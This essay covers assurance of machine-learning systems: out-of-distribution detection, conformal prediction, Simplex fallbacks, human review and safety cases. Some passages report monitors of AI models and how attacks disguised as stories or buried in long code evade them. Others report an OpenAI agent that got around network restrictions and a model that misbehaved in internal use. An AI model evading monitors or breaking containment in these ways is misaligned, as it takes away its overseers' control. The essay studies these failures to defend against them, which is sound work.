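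Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if unusual inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unusual, and the detector catches 95 percent of the unusual inputs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2 percent, are right. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could flag at most about 0.1 percent of ordinary inputs.

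The detector can still be useful, because an input it doesn't flag has only about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being unusual. Whether it is worth having depends on how much disruption each alarm causes. In a car that processes ten images a second, it would give a false alarm about every two seconds. That may be acceptable if the car responds by checking its radar, but the car would be unusable if it braked every time. Uber's engineers faced this problem when they built a one-second delay into their test car's braking.

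### Confident far from the data

A model's confidence is a poor way to detect unfamiliar inputs if the model is confident about everything. Suppose the delivery firm trains a classifier on trips of up to 10 km, and its score for "late" exceeds its score for "on time" by 0.5 × (kilometres − 6). Softmax turns a difference of d into a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). At 10 km the difference is 2, so the model is 88 percent confident that the parcel will be late. For the 30 km motorway run, the difference is 12 and the confidence is 99.9994 percent, although no trip in the training data was that long.

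Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that nearly all ReLU networks have this flaw. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a linear formula in each. If all the numbers in an input keep growing in proportion, the input eventually enters a region and stays there. The scores for the different answers then grow at different constant rates, so the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit and the network's confidence approaches 100 percent. The theorem requires only that no two answers have the same formula in that region, apart from a constant, which is nearly always true of a trained network.

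A threshold on confidence can't catch these inputs, and neither can rescaling the confidence afterwards. The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel brightness has a maximum, so the result doesn't apply directly to images.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks on images of random noise and penalised confident answers to them. This lowered the networks' confidence on noise and on unrelated pictures, and kept accuracy on the original task about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that, for ReLU networks, this class scores higher than the real ones on inputs far from the training data. Both remedies work best for inputs that are nothing like the training data. A new type of vehicle in an ordinary street is harder to handle, since most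 of the picture is familiar.

### Can a detector be learned at all?

The training data contain only ordinary inputs, so a detector has to recognise unusual ones without any examples of them. Suppose the firm's ordinary trips are between 5 and 10 km, and its detector can use only one cut-off, flagging all trips either above or below it. It should flag trips above 10 km if the unusual trips are longer than the ordinary ones, and trips below 5 km if they are shorter. The records of ordinary trips are the same in both cases, so no amount of them will help the firm choose. A detector with two cut-offs would work in both cases.

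Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in general in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable for a set of situations if some method gets ever closer to the best available detector in each of them as the training data grow. They proved that this is impossible if the set includes every situation, because unusual inputs may overlap with ordinary ones. It can be impossible even without overlap, as in the single cut-off example.

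Fang and colleagues consider fully connected networks, in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. They show that if ordinary and unusual inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable for these networks exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the result guarantees little for any realistic amount of data. Their results are more encouraging when the unusual images differ clearly from the ordinary ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere.

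Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think the theory has been too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must be enough for every situation, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount needed may depend on the situation. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. However, a developer who doesn't know which situation to expect still can't tell whether the data are sufficient.

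### A guarantee for familiar cases

Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, puts a guaranteed margin of error around a model's predictions without assuming that the model is accurate. Suppose the firm keeps 99 recent trips out of training and records how many minutes off the model's prediction is for each. It sorts the errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 90th is 12 minutes. For the next trip, it promises a delivery time within 12 minutes of the prediction.

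The promise will hold at least 90 percent of the time if the new trip is exchangeable with the old ones, which means that the hundred trips were equally likely to occur in any order. The new trip's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee also holds for a bad model, but the margin will be too wide to be useful.

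The firm can use the same method to set a detector's threshold so that the detector flags at most 5 percent of ordinary inputs. The method doesn't guarantee how many unusual inputs the detector will catch, because the 99 old cases don't include any.

The 90 percent is also an average. If nine trips in ten are in town, the promise might hold for 95 percent of town trips and only 45 percent of country trips. When country trips rise to half of the total, it will hold for 70 percent overall. Conformal prediction loses its guarantee under a distribution shift, which is when the firm most needs it. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a method that widens the margin after each miss and narrows it after each success, which keeps the long-run average near 90 percent even when conditions change. This suits a parcel firm, which learns the true time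 within the hour and can tolerate some misses.

### Monitors that fail under shift

A runtime monitor checks a system in use and intervenes when something looks wrong. Many monitors are learned models, so distribution shift affects them too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) documents this in probes that Google DeepMind researchers trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that take as input the internal numbers a language model already computes when it processes a request, so they need little extra computation.

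They trained most of the probes only on short requests, because including long ones multiplied the cost of training by 22. They then tested the probes on long requests that surrounded the attack with ordinary computer code, and on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. The table gives rates in percent.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Ordinary long requests flagged |
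|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over the request | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Probe that adds up the highest scores | 9.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 82.1 |
| Probe that takes the highest ten-token average | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

The first probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) and takes the average. If 1,000 attack tokens score 1 and 900,000 code tokens score 0, the average is about 0.001, far too low for an alarm. The second probe picks out the highest-scoring tokens, so ordinary code can't dilute an attack. But among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, a few will probably score high by chance. The third averages the scores of ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average, which mostly avoids both problems.

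If only one long request in 1,000 were an attack, about 93 percent of even the third probe's alarms would be false. Kramár and colleagues therefore use a probe to decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide. The combination works because a large language model handles unfamiliar requests better than a probe does, but Flash also missed a fifth of the disguised attacks. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

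OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to monitor its own models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and refer suspicious cases to automated investigators, which read the whole sequence of actions. This adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is serious and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

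Since November 2026, OpenAI has also had a central service called Control Room that can stop a research job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses permission to continue, so the models aren't left running unsupervised. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the job. Under the August targets, that decision could come an hour after the first sign of trouble, and an agent that sends one request a second could send 3,600 in that time.

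Monitoring can reveal failures that testing missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows the whole session. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards would catch new failures, because OpenAI had used those same failures to design them.

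### Declining to answer

A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, when it is unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way language models are usually scored discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 25 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it gets about 70 right and 30 wrong. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40 instead, it scores 60 and ranks lower on the leaderboard, although it has given no false answers.

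Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence level t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects to gain

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 75 percent the deduction is 3 points, so the guessing model's score falls to 70 − 90 = −20, while the honest one still gets 60.

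An accuracy score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer. In OpenAI's own tests on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined 52 percent. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

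The proposed scoring removes a bad incentive, but it doesn't identify the gaps in a model's knowledge. A model that is 99.9994 percent confident about the motorway run will still answer at any reasonable value of t. When a model does abstain, a person or another system has to handle the case.

### A simple controller at the boundary

The best-understood fallback is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The complex controller operates without restriction while the system is in a state from which the simple one could still keep it safe. When the system reaches the boundary of those states, the switch gives control to the simple controller.

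For example, suppose a learned controller drives a van at 20 metres a second, and the fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 metres. If the switch checks the distance ahead every tenth of a second, the learned controller could accelerate towards an obstacle for that long between checks. At 3 metres per second squared, the van would cover about 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres a second, and would then need 41.2 metres to stop. So if the switch hands over at 43.3 metres, a proof covering only the brake and the switch shows that the van will stop before any stationary obstacle, whatever the learned controller does.

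The proof relies on assumptions about the road. On ice, where the van might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it would need 200 metres to stop. The van also cannot stop in time for a person who steps out 15 metres ahead.

The switch also needs a measurement of the distance. If that comes from a learned vision system that misses a pedestrian, the safeguard fails along with the driver. Simplex therefore works best where a separate, simpler instrument, such as a radar or a pressure gauge, can measure how close the danger is.

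van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give examples of rules that a monitor can enforce, such as keeping a car at least 10 metres behind the vehicle in front, or keeping aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically and 5 nautical miles apart horizontally. They contrast these with rules such as "do not behave erratically", which are hard to express exactly. A rule that is easy to enforce can also be too weak. At 20 metres a second, the van covers 10 metres in half a second.

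### The operating domain

Engineers write down the assumptions behind a system as its operating domain, the conditions they designed it for. A robotaxi's domain might be certain mapped streets, below 70 kilometres an hour, without snow. This makes premise 3 easier to answer, because the developer has to show only that the car can handle situations inside the domain and will detect when it leaves, not that it can handle every situation.

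A car can easily detect that it has left the domain it was designed for when the limit is a street or a speed, because it can measure both. Detection is harder when developers describe the domain in human terms such as "adult chest X-rays", which also cover images from a scanner that was missing from the training data.

Developers can also limit what the learned component may do. According to the National Academies committee, machine learning in surgical robotics mainly handles one part of the procedure, such as identifying organs, tracking instruments or learning to stitch a cut. An error can still hurt the patient, but a surgeon or a conventional controller has a chance to catch it.

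### When there is nowhere safe to stop

Simplex requires a safe state and enough time to reach it. A van on an empty street has both, but one in the middle lane of a motorway may cause a crash by stopping, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. Some of Waymo's cars added to the congestion by standing still during the San Francisco power cut.

In medicine, stopping treatment also carries risks. If an insulin pump's learned controller behaves oddly, switching it off protects the patient from an overdose but exposes them to high blood sugar. A fixed low dose may be a reasonable fallback for some hours, though not for every patient.

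Shutting down an AI agent can't reverse some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. The safeguard has to act before the file is sent, which means either blocking many harmless messages or accepting some leaks.

Training a model is easier to interrupt. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got around the company's network restrictions on 20 September 2026, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The pause was expensive but put nobody in danger.

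### People as the fallback

Many designs hand difficult cases to a person. This works if the person has time to act, can recognise the mistake and doesn't simply accept the machine's answer. If a driver needs five seconds to take control of a van moving at 20 metres a second, the van travels 100 metres in that time. The safety operator in Uber's test car was looking at her phone instead of watching the road.

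Rare errors are hard to spot, even for attentive people. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked participants to look for a tool among other objects. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A reviewer checking alarms that are right 2 percent of the time is in a similar position.

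Advice from a machine can also make experts worse. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays to grade, along with grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were correct about 82 percent of the time when the suggested grade was right, and about 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. Police investigators have shown a milder version of the same problem with face matches.

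A hospital can avoid some of this by having radiologists record their own judgement before they see the machine's. It can also slip in cases with known answers to measure how many errors they catch. Both take time, which the machine was often supposed to save. Without such a measurement, a developer who relies on human review is assuming a success rate that nobody has checked.

### An assurance case for a delivery cart

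An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, based on all these kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasons the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose the delivery firm wants a driverless cart to move parcels around its yard at 2 metres a second. A learned controller steers the cart, and a separate laser scanner applies the brakes if anything is within 1.5 metres, which leaves enough room to stop. The firm claims the cart will drive into a person less than once in a million hours.

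| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The learned controller drives at a person less than once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 supervised hours in the yard without such an event |
| The scanner and brakes fail less than once in 1,000 such events | 3,000 staged approaches to dummies without a collision |
| The controller and the scanner don't fail for the same reasons | Staged approaches at night, in rain and with dummies in black coats |
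| The cart stays where the firm tested it | A gate, and a position check that cuts the power |

Multiplying the first two rates gives less than one collision in a million hours. Each limit has 95 percent confidence by the rule of three, so both hold together with at least 90 percent confidence. The third claim justifies the multiplication, and the fourth makes the test results relevant to daily use.

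Setting out the argument shows a reviewer where to challenge it. If one in ten of the controller's errors happens in heavy rain, and heavy rain also blinds the scanner, the cart could hit someone once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often as claimed. Tests with staged approaches in dry weather would not reveal this. A reviewer should also look for dangers that the case leaves out, such as a worker stepping out from behind a lorry, half a metre in front of the cart.

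### Standards and legal duties

Several standards now describe how to build an assurance case for a learned component. AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, divides the work into six stages and supplies an argument pattern for each: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. At the data stage, for instance, developers must argue that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, so they have to address premise 2 before training.

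UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), a standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, requires a safety case and independent assessment but sets no pass mark for road tests. It also calls for developers to choose measurements that will show whether the claims in the safety case still hold once the vehicle is in use. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI to the existing safety standards for road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues before there is agreement on a full standard.

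Aviation has moved more cautiously. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's machine learning guidance, from 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them and leaves more independent systems for later. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on detailed rules.

These documents set out what developers should argue, but they don't supply the missing evidence. A developer can follow all six stages of AMLAS and still be unable to show that a pedestrian detector fails less than once in a billion hours. The National Academies committee's advice to design for a component that will often be wrong is more useful, because it makes the safety case depend on parts that engineers know how to verify. The committee also admits in its research agenda that the methods for designing this way are incomplete.

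The EU's AI Act turns some of this into law for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, use sufficiently representative training data, keep logs, and make the system suitably accurate and robust. They must also design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. An amending law has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law doesn't set a failure rate, so providers still have to decide what is accurate enough and defend that choice.

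### Safety cases for training

Developers of the largest language models have also taken up the idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a document that a developer prepares before a major decision, such as releasing a model, and that an independent third party reviews. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended this to training by proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

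The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises the technical measures. Developers should remove rewards for cheating from the training environments and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They should also use the models they are training to attack the containment, and keep tamper-proof records of the models' actions. A serious alert should be able to pause a training run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

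By November, according to Raj, OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to have an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that these requirements slow its releases. It is unclear how an approved case compares with the standard that OpenAI had described as an aspiration six weeks earlier.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried, among other things, that the method depends on listing the risks, and a list can be incomplete. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which seems right, since a blocked attempt is evidence about the model as well as the safeguard.

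The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve a run. He would add the board and members of the technical staff. They all belong to the company, whereas a conventional safety case goes to an independent reviewer.

### Does a safety case confirm what its authors want?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and proposed that analysts try to show that it is unsafe instead. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had treated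 the document as a paperwork exercise.

Critics of safety cases for AI make similar complaints. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) accept in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a badly made case can become "paper safety", a rubber stamp for a decision already taken. They reply that a proper safety case begins with a search for hazards before development and continues until the system goes out of service, so its main purpose is to collect evidence about risks.

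They find that many published cases for frontier AI fall short of this because they address whether a finished model is safe to release. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, with crash-free test flights only part of the evidence. They also criticise a published template that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument to connect them.

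Starting the safety case earlier helps, because a hazard found during design is cheaper to fix and therefore easier to admit, but it doesn't change the writers' incentives. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case were paid to produce it for an aircraft that was already flying, and an AI developer's staff may be writing about a model their company needs to sell. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents, in which people imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain why. That is close to what Leveson asked for, if a dissent can stop the run.

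An outside reviewer with the power to refuse approval is a stronger protection, though reviewers can also become too close to the companies they examine. For the delivery cart, the reviewer would need access to the yard, time to test the cart with coats and weather that the firm had not thought of, and the authority to keep it switched off until the firm had fixed any problems the tests revealed.
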